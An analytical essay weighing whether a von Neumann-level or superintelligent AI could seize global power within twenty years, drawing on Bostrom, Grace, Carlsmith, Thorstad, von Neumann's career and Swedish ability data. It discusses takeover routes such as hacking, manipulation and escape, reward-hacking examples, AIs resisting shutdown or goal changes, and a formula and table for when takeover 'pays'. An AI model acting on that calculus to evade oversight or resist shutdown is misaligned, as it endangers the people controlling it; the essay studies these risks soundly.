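# Could an AI as Intelligent as von Neumann, or More So, Win a Global Struggle for Power Within Twenty Years?

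## What does the question mean?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more AIs gain control of the world that humans cannot reverse. The best-known account is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about what might happen once machines surpass people at thinking. The narrower question here is whether an AI that matches or exceeds the most gifted humans, and whose aims conflict with those of people and states, could gain enough economic, political and military power to prevail within ten or twenty years. Power means the ability to determine what happens when others want something else, through wealth, authority, alliances or force.

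The yardstick for "most gifted" is John von Neumann (1903–1957), a Hungarian-born mathematician who worked on set theory, quantum mechanics, game theory, early computers and the atomic bomb. Ulam, a friend of 25 years, called him "a universal intellect" in his obituary, *John von Neumann*. His speed impressed colleagues as much as his range. Blair (1957), in *Passing of a Great Mind*, tells of a problem that took a famous mathematician a week's journey on the Trans-Siberian Railroad. Von Neumann solved it on a train to Chicago, with a running time of 15 hours and 26 minutes. The physicist Hans Bethe, who directed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, wondered whether such a brain indicated "a species superior to that of man". These are anecdotes, mostly from admirers, and not measurements of his ability, but they explain the choice because few people have come so close to the top in so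 many fields at once. A von Neumann-level AI is one whose general intellectual ability matches that of people like him.

Some definitions of "intelligence" settle the question at once. AISafety.info, a website that introduces newcomers to AI risk, counts as intelligence any traits that go into making effective decisions. In that sense of the word, a sufficiently intelligent AI wins conflicts almost by definition. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses the word more narrowly, for planning, learning, communicating, deducing, remembering and similar abilities, and expressly leaves out "achieving objectives". His usage is better here because it leaves open whether an AI that thinks better than people would also get its way against them. He grants that ability has many dimensions, but argues that some minds can still be better than others, just as a mansion can be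 preferable to a shack even though houses also differ in many ways.

### Four hypotheticals

People who disagree about takeover often have different AIs in mind. The most modest case is a single AI at von Neumann's level, thinking about as well and as fast as he did. It would have some practical advantages, since artificial systems, as Carlsmith mentions, need not tire after hours or degrade after decades. But it would still be one very able mind in a world of billions, and people's cooperation would matter to it as much as it did to him.

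That AI could also run many copies of itself. Bostrom calls a group of identical or nearly identical programs with a common goal a "copy clan", in a passage included in Pollock's notes on *Superintelligence*. Large human organisations waste effort because their members want different things, and a copy clan would not have that problem. But Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on Bostrom's book in 2014, observed in *Superintelligence 5* that human groups often think productively because their members differ in knowledge and approach. A copy clan might lack this advantage, since a thousand copies of one mind would start out with the same blind spots.

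A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human in nearly all intellectual work. In his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), Scott Alexander considers the objection that a single superintelligence might be powerless on its own, just as a lone human with nothing to build from would be torn apart by lions, even though human civilisation is dangerous to them. He answers that the lone human has no civilisation to exploit, whereas a superintelligence would arrive in the middle of ours, with its networks, markets and people. This explains where a single mind might find leverage, but does not show that the leverage would be enough.

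With many superintelligences, the outcome depends mostly on whether they work together. If they share aims, they resemble one superintelligence that can do more things at once. If they don't, they may check one another. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) points out that AIs only slightly less capable than the leader may be able to resist it. But humans could still lose control to the AIs as a group, even if no single AI ever dominated the rest.

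### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom distinguishes three ways an intellect could exceed ours, and *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) reproduces his wording. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

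The argument that an AI could think much faster than people starts from hardware. Carlsmith, following Bostrom, notes that neurons fire at most some hundreds of times a second, while a modern processor can run at about two billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times faster. But a computer may need an enormous number of steps to do what a brain does in a few, so that ratio does not apply to thought. Even if an AI did think much faster, the rest of the world would run at its old pace and, as Grace says in her summary, would seem very slow to it.

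Adding people helps most when a task can be split into parts. Grace gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. One person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, but ten people searching side by side would be only a bit faster than one. A group of von Neumann copies could in principle grow into a collective superintelligence without any member being smarter than he was. But the group would have to outperform "any current cognitive system", which includes large companies, governments and whole scientific fields, so a few hundred copies would probably fall short.

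Quality is the hardest form to picture. Grace explains it by comparing humans with other animals, which could not do some of the things humans do however fast they thought. Bostrom suspected that a better mind could solve some problems that a loosely organised collective could not, namely those with many interlocking parts and no intermediate steps that can be checked separately. He thought these might include some kinds of strategic thinking. If he was right, a million von Neumanns could transform engineering but still plan a global campaign only slightly better than a good general staff would. Bostrom also held that each form could eventually build the others, so the limits of one need not last.

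He went on to list six "cognitive superpowers" that would matter to an AI seeking control of the world. Grace summarises them, with their uses, in *Superintelligence 8*:

| Superpower | Use in a takeover |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself smarter |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, winning support, steering what people do |
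| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure; escaping control |
| Technology research | Creating military force and surveillance |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to pay for the rest |

Bostrom says an AI has a "superpower" only if its ability in that area substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. An AI that could out-hack any living person would not have the hacking superpower if the world's security engineers, using their own software, could together keep it out. By this standard, a single AI at von Neumann's level has none of the six superpowers.

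An AI might not need all of them either. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, argues for watching for "crucial capabilities", such as cyberwarfare or social manipulation, which an AI could have while remaining mediocre elsewhere. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) uses the word "savant" for a system that greatly exceeds humans in only one or a few domains, a definition that includes pocket calculators. The strongest AI systems of December 2026 have much broader but still uneven abilities. They surpass the best humans at much of mathematics and coding, but are less reliable in visual perception and open-ended research. So an AI could become superhuman at something that brings power well before it matches von Neumann in every domain.

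### What would count as winning

In this report, winning means gaining what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow "complete world domination". A takeover happens if the AI uses that advantage. Later writers have tried to make the definition easier to apply. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) requires effective countermeasures against every possible move by the opponents. Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, requires that an actor be able to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while it continues to develop its own, and that it be plausibly willing to do so. Pimpale's definition is useful because one could check whether an actor meets it. It also makes clear that an AI could win without running people's daily lives.

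Becoming rich does not count as winning if a government can still seize the wealth. In the discussion under Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, considered a firm whose AI had made it economically dominant. He thought others were significantly more likely to confiscate the firm's assets by force than the firm was to take the world's resources without serious repercussions.

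Influence is harder to separate from control. Sotala imagines an AI that officially only advises a corporation. Its advice has never been wrong, and no employee will risk their job by going against it. The AI has influence as long as the directors could drop it and survive the consequences. If they no longer could, and governments couldn't either, it would be reasonable to call this a takeover, even if nobody had used force or broken a law.

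An AI that killed millions of people before being shut down would have caused a catastrophe but lost the struggle for power. Sotala uses the term "major strategic advantage" for the ability to pose a catastrophic risk to society, which he defines as serious global damage with ten million or more deaths. This doesn't require superhuman intelligence, since, as he notes, whoever has authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war. According to the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction, because the winner may have to be safe from future attacks as well as present ones.

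The early nuclear age shows how different a large advantage can be from a decisive one. Until 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs. One commenter on Grace's post argued that it could have used them to dominate the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory and army, and most of its manufacturing, in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities would more likely have led it to send its forces across the rest of Europe. Nobody can test either claim, but a decisive advantage should not leave the outcome open to dispute, as the American monopoly did.

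It also matters who holds the advantage. Much recent writing is about states. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), suggest that a nation with sole possession of superintelligence might overwhelm its rivals as the Conquistadors did the Aztecs. If the AI obeyed that nation throughout, the nation, not the AI, would have won. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) doubts that states could rely on such obedience, because advanced AI systems will likely have goals of their own. It also lists, as an open research question, what level of intelligence a decisive strategic advantage would require.

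### The clock and the chain

The ten to twenty years begin when the first von Neumann-level AI exists, so the question of what it could do is separate from forecasts of when it will arrive. Everything a takeover requires has to fit inside the period, including any copying or self-improvement, gathering money and allies, building machines, and the struggle itself. A later AI that appears in year eight has at most twelve years left. Because real systems improve unevenly, people will probably disagree about when the period began, perhaps by several years. That disagreement would matter much more for a takeover that needs nineteen years than for one that needs weeks.

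For the AI to win, four things must all be true. Its aims must conflict with ours. It must be capable enough. It must get an opening to act. And the resistance, from people, states and other AIs, must fail. In symbols, with A for conflicting aims, C for capability, O for an opening and F for the failure of resistance:

P(win) = P(A) × P(C given A) × P(O given A and C) × P(F given A, C and O)

If each of the four factors were 80 percent, the product would be about 41 percent; at 50 percent each, it would be about 6 percent. These numbers are only illustrations, but they show how moderate doubt about every factor can lead to strong doubt about the conclusion.

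Each link can break while the others hold. An AI may be aligned, meaning that its aims match those of the people it is meant to serve. Or its aims may differ from theirs without leading to a fight: AISafety.info suggests that an AI at roughly our level of power might make deals with us, and that only a much more capable one might try to seize control. (Instrumental convergence, the thesis that power is useful for almost any goal, is the usual reason for expecting trouble at this link.)

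An AI might lack the capability to win either because it never becomes intelligent enough or because its intelligence doesn't give it enough power. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, accepts for the sake of argument that a sufficiently intelligent system would dominate, but doubts that an AI could become that intelligent by rewriting itself, because better predictions depend on data that it has to collect from the world. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom Grace quotes, doubts that a large gain in intelligence brings a similarly large gain in power. Bostrom had compared a superintelligence facing humanity to a man facing a mouse, and Davis asked what would follow if it were more like an elephant facing a mouse.

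Of the four links, the opening can come about in the most ways. Sotala's list includes escape by manipulating people or exploiting a technical flaw, and release by the AI's own makers, who might want profit, believe the system safe, or be desperate. Blocking one route leaves the others open, so this link may deserve a high probability even if each route is unlikely. That is a fair objection to anyone who is reassured by multiplying four modest numbers. The links also depend on one another. A more capable AI would be better at finding an opening and harder to resist, so someone who raises their estimate for the second link should usually raise the third and fourth too.

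Finally, resistance can begin before the AI is ready. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that some leaders who fear a rival's monopoly on power may take preventive action. Sotala points out that an AI that expects a rival AI to move first also has reason to act early, even if its chance of success is slim, when waiting would reduce that chance further. With several misaligned AIs, there might therefore be more takeover attempts but fewer successful ones.

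Carlsmith built a similar chain of six premises, each conditional on the ones before it, and estimated a roughly 5 percent chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. In May 2022 he raised this to more than 10 percent. His figure does not directly answer this question, because it accounts for the possibility that nobody builds such systems, which this question excludes, and it allows for takeovers that need more than twenty years.

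## How much power has exceptional intelligence given people?

Biography and social statistics give some idea of how much power intelligence brings, because some people have always been much cleverer than others. Von Neumann is a good first case because few mathematicians have worked so closely with a government.

### Von Neumann in Washington

Von Neumann joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, in 1943. According to the Nuclear Museum's profile, his main contribution was conceiving and designing the explosive lenses, which focus a blast inwards so that it squeezes the bomb's core evenly. Blair, who was writing a tribute and may have been generous, credited his work on implosion with speeding up the bomb by at least a year. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, notes that the project took a hundred thousand people several years,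 and that von Neumann's arrival "did not reduce it to an afternoon". She suspects that the individuals who made the most difference were the ones running it. Even if Blair was right, von Neumann's work saved a year only because the government was already supplying the workforce, the money and the plutonium.

In May 1945 von Neumann attended a meeting in Robert Oppenheimer's office at Los Alamos to consider which Japanese cities to bomb (Target Committee, 1945). He oversaw calculations of the blast size, the likely number of deaths and the best height for the explosion. The committee listed Kyoto among its four best targets. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War and a lawyer by training, overruled the committee and rejected Kyoto because of its cultural importance, and Nagasaki took its place, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office.

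Von Neumann's influence grew after the war, and few scientists have had more access to power. He chaired the Air Force's panel on ballistic missiles, and Blair calls him the most influential scientific force behind the American decision to speed up work on intercontinental missiles. In October 1954 President Eisenhower chose him for the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the country's nuclear programme (*Atomic Energy Commission*, Physics Today, 1954). When he was dying of cancer, the Secretary of Defense and most of the Air Force's leaders gathered in his hospital suite to ask for his judgement.

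But the people he advised could always reject his advice. In 1954 he testified for Oppenheimer, whom the Atomic Energy Commission was investigating over alleged Communist ties. The Commission revoked Oppenheimer's clearance anyway, according to *Von Neumann's venture into United States politics*, and at the hearing on his own appointment von Neumann was questioned about his personal and political connections.

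Von Neumann's biggest disagreement with American policy was about war with the Soviet Union. He believed that the two countries would eventually fight, and that the United States should attack before the Soviets could build up a nuclear arsenal. Blair quotes him as saying in 1950, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" The United States never launched such a war. American Heritage's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a notice of a book about him, says that generals, members of Congress and the philosopher Bertrand Russell made the same argument. Gentile, a military historian, writes that the idea became widespread but went against a strong American ideal of never striking first, so leaders often advocated it cryptically. When the Secretary of the Navy openly called for a war for peace in August 1950, the government disowned the speech.

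Blair reports a remark, not a formal proposal, so it is difficult to know how hard von Neumann tried to change the policy. Still, he was probably the cleverest person at most of the meetings he attended, the officials who mattered listened to him, and many powerful people already agreed with him. That wasn't enough to persuade the government on a question where its leaders had political and moral reasons of their own. He succeeded much more often on technical matters, such as whether a missile design would work, where officials wanted the right answer and could not find it themselves.

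### What Swedish test scores show

Sweden offers much more evidence than a single career can, because for decades its army tested nearly every young man at about 18, and researchers can link the scores to what the men did later. The cognitive test covers verbal, spatial, technical and logical ability, and is scored from 1 to 9. A score of 5 covers the middle 20 percent of men and a 9 the top 4 percent. Each point is worth half a standard deviation, or about 7.5 IQ points. Psychologists also interviewed recruits and gave them a leadership score, based on qualities such as social maturity and emotional stability.

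*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) compares politicians with members of other elite occupations on these scores. The averages below are for 2011 and cover men born between 1951 and 1980. The average Swedish man scores slightly above 5 on both measures.

| Occupation | Cognitive score | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates for local councils who were not elected | 5.5 | 5.5 |
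| Local councillors | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |

Swedish politicians are clearly brighter than the people they represent, and the gap is larger for more important offices. Family background does not explain most of the gap, since elected politicians outscore their brothers by 70 percent as much as they outscore the population. But members of parliament score a point below doctors, most of whom hold no political office. Economists have the second-highest cognitive scores in the table but nearly the lowest leadership scores.

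The pattern in business looks similar. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2015), in *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, studied 1.3 million men, of whom about 26,000 ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. The median chief executive of a large company, defined as one with more than 10 billion kronor (about 1.2 billion dollars) in assets, was in the top 17 percent of men for cognitive ability. He was in the top 8 percent for the non-cognitive traits that the army's psychologists assessed, such as persistence and willingness to take responsibility. These traits were also the best predictor of who would become a chief executive, followed by cognitive ability and then height. By the study's estimates, each extra centimetre of height helped a man's chances about as much as 0.9 of an IQ point.

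Intelligence improved a man's odds of running a large company. About 17 percent of large-company chief executives came from the top 4 percent of men in cognitive ability, so a man in that group was roughly five times as likely to hold the job as a man outside it. But high intelligence was far from sufficient. For every large-company chief executive, there were more than a hundred men in managerial jobs who had a better combination of traits than the median large-company chief executive but never got the top job in those seven years.

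Researchers disagree about whether cognitive ability keeps rising with income among the highest earners. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, studied 59,000 Swedish men and found that average ability rose strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year. Above that it stayed flat, at about one standard deviation above the mean, and the top 1 percent scored slightly lower than the men just below them. According to Linköping University (2023), the study found no evidence that people with extraordinary wages had more cognitive ability than those earning half as much. The University of Amsterdam (2023) suggests that luck and social background probably play a major role, and cautions that the results may not hold for women or other countries.

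These findings may not even hold for Finland. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, ran a similar analysis on the test scores of 476,000 Finnish conscripts and found no plateau. Men in the top 1 percent of earners were on average at the 80th percentile of ability, 12 percentiles above men at the 90th percentile of earnings, who were in turn only 8 above men at the 80th. His wage data replace the highest wages with a single lower figure, which would tend to hide a steep rise at the top rather than create one. Terviö marked the note as a very preliminary first draft. He considered the treatment of capital income and differences in how seriously young men took the tests, but could not explain why the countries differed.

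For the question of power the disagreement matters less than it seems. In both countries the average top earner would be roughly the fifth or sixth cleverest boy in a class of thirty. Someone who believed that intelligence was the main route to wealth would have expected a much more exceptional group. (Earnings are also only a rough guide to power. A Swedish mayor earned about two-thirds as much as the head of a medium-sized company, but ran schools, child care and care for the elderly.)

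A more serious problem with applying these studies to von Neumann is that the Swedish test puts everyone in the top 4 percent into the same category, so a good engineer and a once-in-a-century genius could get the same score. Also, if von Neumann was one in a million, which may understate his rarity, a sample of 1.3 million men would contain only one or two people like him. Even if half of all such people came to rule countries, the averages would barely change. The studies are therefore good evidence that ordinary differences in intelligence bring moderate advantages, but weak evidence about the effects of extraordinary differences.

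### Authority, trust and inherited knowledge

One explanation for these moderate advantages is that power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get large numbers of people to cooperate. A president can send an army abroad because soldiers, officials and courts accept the authority of the office, and they would do so even if the president were less clever. A chief executive can spend billions because the board, the banks and the staff accept the executive's authority to do so. People who expect brilliant scheming to win may be generalising too much from games like Go and *Diplomacy*, whose rules remove nearly everything except strategic reasoning. An AI trained to excel at coding or science might therefore gain little of the ability that brings power, though an AI could have a politician's skills as well.

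This argument is mostly right about how power works today, but it separates intelligence from trust too sharply. Persuading people and judging their motives also take intelligence, and experiments on AI persuasion can test whether AIs do them well. People also come to trust advisers who keep being right, as the Air Force did with von Neumann. Intelligence can earn authority, but only slowly, in competition with other qualities, and with other people's consent.

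Grace thinks humans became powerful because they share their discoveries and accumulate them over generations. She therefore disputes the common argument that we dominate other species because we are more intelligent, and that something more intelligent still would dominate us. She imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average person in present-day America. Alice may struggle all day for a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes mostly from other people's intelligence. Someone as intelligent as Alice who lived in Bob's time wouldn't have technology far beyond his. She would mostly buy the same things, perhaps with a somewhat larger income.

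If so, an AI twice as clever as any human would not get technology twice as good. It would contribute more to what society produces than any one person, and could perhaps claim a larger share of what everyone else had made. To get the weapons and factories needed for a takeover, it would have to outproduce a society. Grace thinks that people who expect this of one slightly superhuman mind are confusing the actions of a human with those of a human society.

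Her argument is less reassuring than it may appear, as she recognises. An AI can read much of what humanity has written, and her best guess is that AIs will easily surpass people at extracting knowledge from that writing and at coordinating with one another. If culture and cooperation made humans powerful, an entity better at both is dangerous in a way that a lone genius is not. It might still lack the things that society chooses to give its members, such as legal rights, jobs, and the right to own property. Some useful knowledge is also hard to find in writing, because people pass it on by working together or build it into machines.

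The economist Garett Jones points out that individual IQ is only modestly correlated with individual income, while a country's average score is strongly correlated with how rich and well run it is. His explanation is that people in societies with higher average scores tend to save and cooperate more, and everyone there benefits from their neighbours' abilities as well as their own. The correlation doesn't prove this, since prosperity also brings schooling and better health, which raise test scores, and the data from many poor countries are bad. Still, inventors' abilities plausibly benefit their country more than themselves. Richard Trevithick, a pioneer of the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but Britain, which had many engineers like him, became the leading industrial power and built a global empire.

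Von Neumann's career is therefore a better guide to what one AI at his level could do than to what a million could do together. Grace similarly argues that the chance of a takeover depends on the total amount of thinking the AIs do. The spillovers from a million such AIs could benefit the group itself, whereas Trevithick's inventions mostly enriched other people.

### Would a wider gap change the result?

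Many people who worry about AI accept all of this about humans but deny that it applies to machines. They say that human brains are nearly identical, so comparing a clever person with an average one reveals very little about what intelligence can do. It would be like judging how much height matters in basketball by comparing players who differ by a centimetre.

Grace doubts that humans are so alike. She puts the gap between the best and worst chess players at about 2,000 Elo points, which means the weaker player can expect to score about one point in 100,000 games. The gap between an amateur and a player who picks moves at random is, by rough guesses, 400 to 2,800 points. AI took about four decades, from the 1950s to 1997, to go from amateur level to world champion level. So humans differ enormously at some mental tasks, but exceptional skill at chess has not given world champions control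 of the world.

Still, chess skill is a narrow ability that few people would expect to bring power. We know less about how widely people differ in the abilities that would matter most for a takeover. Even if they differ widely, evidence about people only shows what happens within the human range. If one standard deviation of intelligence brings a moderate advantage, twenty might bring twenty times that advantage, much less because of diminishing returns, or much more because at some point the other side can no longer follow what is going on. The Swedish data cannot show which of these is right.

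Geniuses may also have little power because few of them want it. Von Neumann accepted government posts but never ran for office, and by Blair's account, what he loved aside from work was a good party. Sweden's doctors presumably include many people who could have made a career in parliament but preferred medicine. This explanation would not apply to an AI that wanted power. The point is a strong one because studies of who holds power don't separate the ability to get it from the wish to have it.

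The table of Swedish politicians allows a rough check. All of the people in its first four rows wanted office enough to stand for it, or at least to let a party put them on its list. Among them, cognitive scores rise from 5.5 for the losing candidates to 6.4 for members of parliament, a difference of about half a standard deviation. Leadership scores rise a little more, from 5.5 to 6.6. So intelligence seems to help those who do seek power, by about as much as personality does. It doesn't come close to deciding the outcome. (A local candidate who never wanted to enter parliament still muddies the comparison.)

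The argument that most worries people compares humans with chimpanzees. Chimpanzees are among our closest relatives, and their brains are about a third the size of ours but built on much the same plan. Yet humans decide whether chimpanzees keep their forests. If a fairly small change in brains gave humans so much power over chimpanzees, a similar step beyond humans might leave us equally powerless. Evidence about differences in intelligence among humans would not count against this, just as studying such differences among chimpanzees would not have predicted the Moon landings.

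Grace replies that the small differences between humans and other primates may include the ones that allow us to communicate. If so, the important change was from learning alone to learning from everyone, and an AI that thought better than us would not necessarily make another change of that kind. The timing supports her. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and for most of that time people with brains like ours lived in small groups of foragers. They began farming only around 12,000 years ago. Their intelligence did not give them control of the planet until they had accumulated enough knowledge and their population had grown large enough.

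But that delay is a poor guide to how long an AI would need. Our ancestors had to discover everything for themselves, whereas an AI starts with what they discovered. Some AIs might also learn together in ways that humans can't, for instance by copying what one has learned directly into the others, and this might be as large a change as language was. However, humans start with much more control over AI than any ape ever had over us. Chimpanzees did not build the first humans, train them or own the buildings they lived in, and no chimpanzee could recognise what was happening and organise against it.

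I think the comparison shows only that a large enough gap in the ability to learn, plan and cooperate can make the weaker side's wishes irrelevant.

The chimpanzee comparison does not show that a von Neumann-level AI would have such an advantage over people. By definition, that AI would be only as far ahead of ordinary people as von Neumann was, and he spent his career advising officials who sometimes ignored him. The comparison applies to superintelligence, or to very large numbers of AIs that learn from one another.

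### Great mathematicians without power

AI systems already surpass the best human mathematicians at much of their work, yet they have no power of their own. They cannot vote or hold office, and the companies that run them collect the income and decide what they work on. In 2022 Grace wrote that the world might look similar if her argument about individual intelligence holds. Somewhat superhuman AIs would do impressive work, many people would buy and use it, and the proceeds would go to the AIs' human owners.

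Mathematics is an especially clear case of a field where a single mind can get ahead of everyone. Grace gives the example of a problem at difficulty level 10 when several people can solve problems at level 9 but nobody can solve a 10. Humanity as a whole can't solve it either, so the first AI that can has surpassed all of society while being only slightly better than the best human. Building a weapon is different because it takes materials and labour as well as insight. But anyone who reads a proof can use it, so an AI that publishes one gives everyone else the same knowledge.

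This is decent evidence that superhuman ability in an intellectual field does not turn into power by itself, but much weaker evidence that an AI with such ability could not gain power if it tried. These systems work mainly on tasks that people give them, and they are less reliable at other things a takeover would require. They have also been this good for only a short time, and even von Neumann took about a decade to go from his first wartime work at Los Alamos to a seat on the Atomic Energy Commission.

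Some discoveries would also bring power as well as admiration. A mathematician who found a fast way to break a widely used cipher could read other people's messages, and perhaps enter their bank accounts, without needing anyone's trust or permission. But the mathematician could spend only a few hours a day exploiting the discovery, and could be arrested. An AI that made the same discovery could use it faster and in many places at once, if it had access to the networks and a reason to keep the method secret.

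## Why would a powerful AI come into conflict with humans?

An AI can be better than people at mathematics without wanting anything they have, so capability alone doesn't create a conflict, though it affects who would win one. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Gans (2018) models a "jungle" economy, in which stronger agents can take what weaker ones own. In this economy, people who switch on a stronger AI lose their possessions only if its interests differ from theirs and it has a use for more than it could get without taking from them. For example, a strong AI that needed only one warehouse of steel, and could get that much without taking it from people, would leave their steel alone.

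Gans's jungle model leaves out trade, and its simplest version also leaves out the future. These omissions matter because an AI with only short-term aims has no use for power that would take years to gather, and an AI that can buy what it needs cheaply has little reason to steal it. So a serious conflict requires an AI with long-term aims that compete with ours, and seizing control must serve those aims better than dealing with us.

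### Where an AI's aims come from

Companies have good commercial reasons to build AIs that pursue goals, because such AIs can plan work as well as do it. But developers can't simply write a goal into a modern AI. They reward some behaviour during training, and the AI learns whatever tendencies earned the reward. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It learned to value the keys themselves, and where there were plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent was rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, so it put a bucket over its head. These were simple agents in toy worlds, but each did something nobody had wanted.

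An AI could also have a goal without pursuing it by every possible means. Grace imagines a range of devices for keeping a room at 68 degrees, from a thermostat to a system that buys research, influences the owner's culture and builds a mining empire to do it. Most useful AIs could be far less extreme than that system, and customers might prefer them that way. Grace observes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways.

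She also doubts that many AIs would look far enough ahead for gaining power to be useful to them. Someone who cares only about winning a timed chess game shouldn't spend that time earning money for lessons. People often plan years ahead but rarely a century, so companies have little reason to train AIs with very long horizons. This argument is stronger against an AI that wants to fill the galaxy with something than against a takeover within twenty years. A horizon of five or ten years might be enough for a takeover, and many businesses would like an AI that could run a project that long.

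### Why different aims might lead to the same conflict

Bostrom expects an AI's aims to compete with ours because of instrumental convergence, which means that almost any lasting goal would give an AI some of the same intermediate aims. For example, an AI whose goal is to prove theorems can't prove them after people have switched it off, so it has a reason to stop them from doing so. It also has a reason to stop people from rewriting its goal, because its later self would then work on something else. More computers would let it prove more theorems, and money would buy more computers. But people own the computers and the money, and they control the off-switch, so the AI would have reasons to weaken their control even if it weren't hostile to them.

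The same steps work for making paperclips, curing a disease or raising a company's revenue, so the argument doesn't depend on knowing what the AI wants. An AI and humans can also come into conflict without having opposed final goals. Grace gives the example of one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. A world of red cubes could satisfy both, but they are rivals if there isn't enough energy for both projects.

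Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals but thinks this proves much less than people suppose. Money would help him with many of his own goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. For the argument to work, an AI must actually pursue power, and do so to the point that humans permanently lose control. Ordinary misalignment doesn't imply anything so extreme. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it would be unlikely to take over the world as a result.

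Some researchers have tried to close this gap with mathematics. The best-known result is a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. To illustrate it, suppose an agent can either shut itself down or enter a room, where it can settle in one of two places. If we randomly assign a different reward to each of the three outcomes, the highest reward will be inside the room two times out of three. With ten places in the room, it will be there ten times out of eleven. Staying active leaves more options open than shutting down, so under most possible reward schemes the agent does better by staying active.

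Thorstad replies by replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the same counting implies that most agents would go there and stay. Anyone who finds this absurd, because a sensible agent would see that those states are much alike, should also distrust the counting when it implies that most agents would avoid shutdown. The deeper problem is that training doesn't instil values at random. There are many more ways to harm an old lady at a crossing than to help her, but that doesn't make a decently brought-up person likely to harm her.

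This is a convincing objection to using the theorem as evidence about real AIs, but Thorstad's grounds for optimism are weaker. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. But an AI with terrible aims and ordinary prudence would give the same answer, so the exchange perhaps shows only that the model understands what people want to hear. A takeover also doesn't require most AIs to seek power. If companies build many kinds of powerful AI, one kind with the wrong aims might be enough to start a conflict, though it would probably have to deal with the other AIs as well as humans.

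### The price of taking over

Grace objects that taking control of the universe would require too much effort to be a sensible way to pursue nearly any human goal. She would like some good romance in her life, and such control would in principle help, but trying to get it would be an absurd way to find a partner. An AI might find a takeover easier than she would, but it would have to be so much easier that the plan went from "laughably unhelpful" to better than every alternative. She imagines AIs that try to increase Amazon's market share and succeed so well that people wonder whether they are buying too much, yet killing everyone is never the best way for them to sell more goods.

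Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, turns this comparison into a formula. An AI earns a reward r in every period that it keeps running. In each period there is a probability p that people shut it down for good. It can end that risk by seizing control, at a one-off cost C. The number β, between 0 and 1, measures far-sightedness: the AI values a reward in the next period at β times the same reward now. Seizing control pays if

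βr/(1 − β) − C > r/(1 − β(1 − p))

The left side is what the AI can expect after a takeover, and the right side is what it can expect if it cooperates. Suppose β is 0.99 and p is 1 percent. Cooperation is then worth about 50r, and takeover is worth 99r minus whatever the AI loses in carrying it out, so the AI would accept losses of up to about 49 periods' reward to take over. If β is only 0.9, cooperation is worth about 9.2r and takeover at most 9r. This short-sighted AI wouldn't take over even if its only loss were the one period's reward it would forgo in the process.

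Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, which is exactly what is in doubt here. It is easy to add the possibility of failure. Suppose a failed attempt leaves the AI with nothing. Then, even if trying costs nothing else, the far-sighted AI needs a chance of success of at least the following:

| Chance of shutdown per period | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 92 percent |
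| 1 percent | 51 percent |
| 50 percent | 2 percent |

An AI that feels safe should attempt a takeover only if it is nearly certain to win, while one that expects people to replace it soon has little to lose by trying even when it will probably fail. This is worrying because companies replace their models often. But this reasoning assumes that the AI cares about its own future rewards. If it cared instead about a goal such as advancing cancer research, and expected its successor to do the research just as well, it would lose very little by being shut down.

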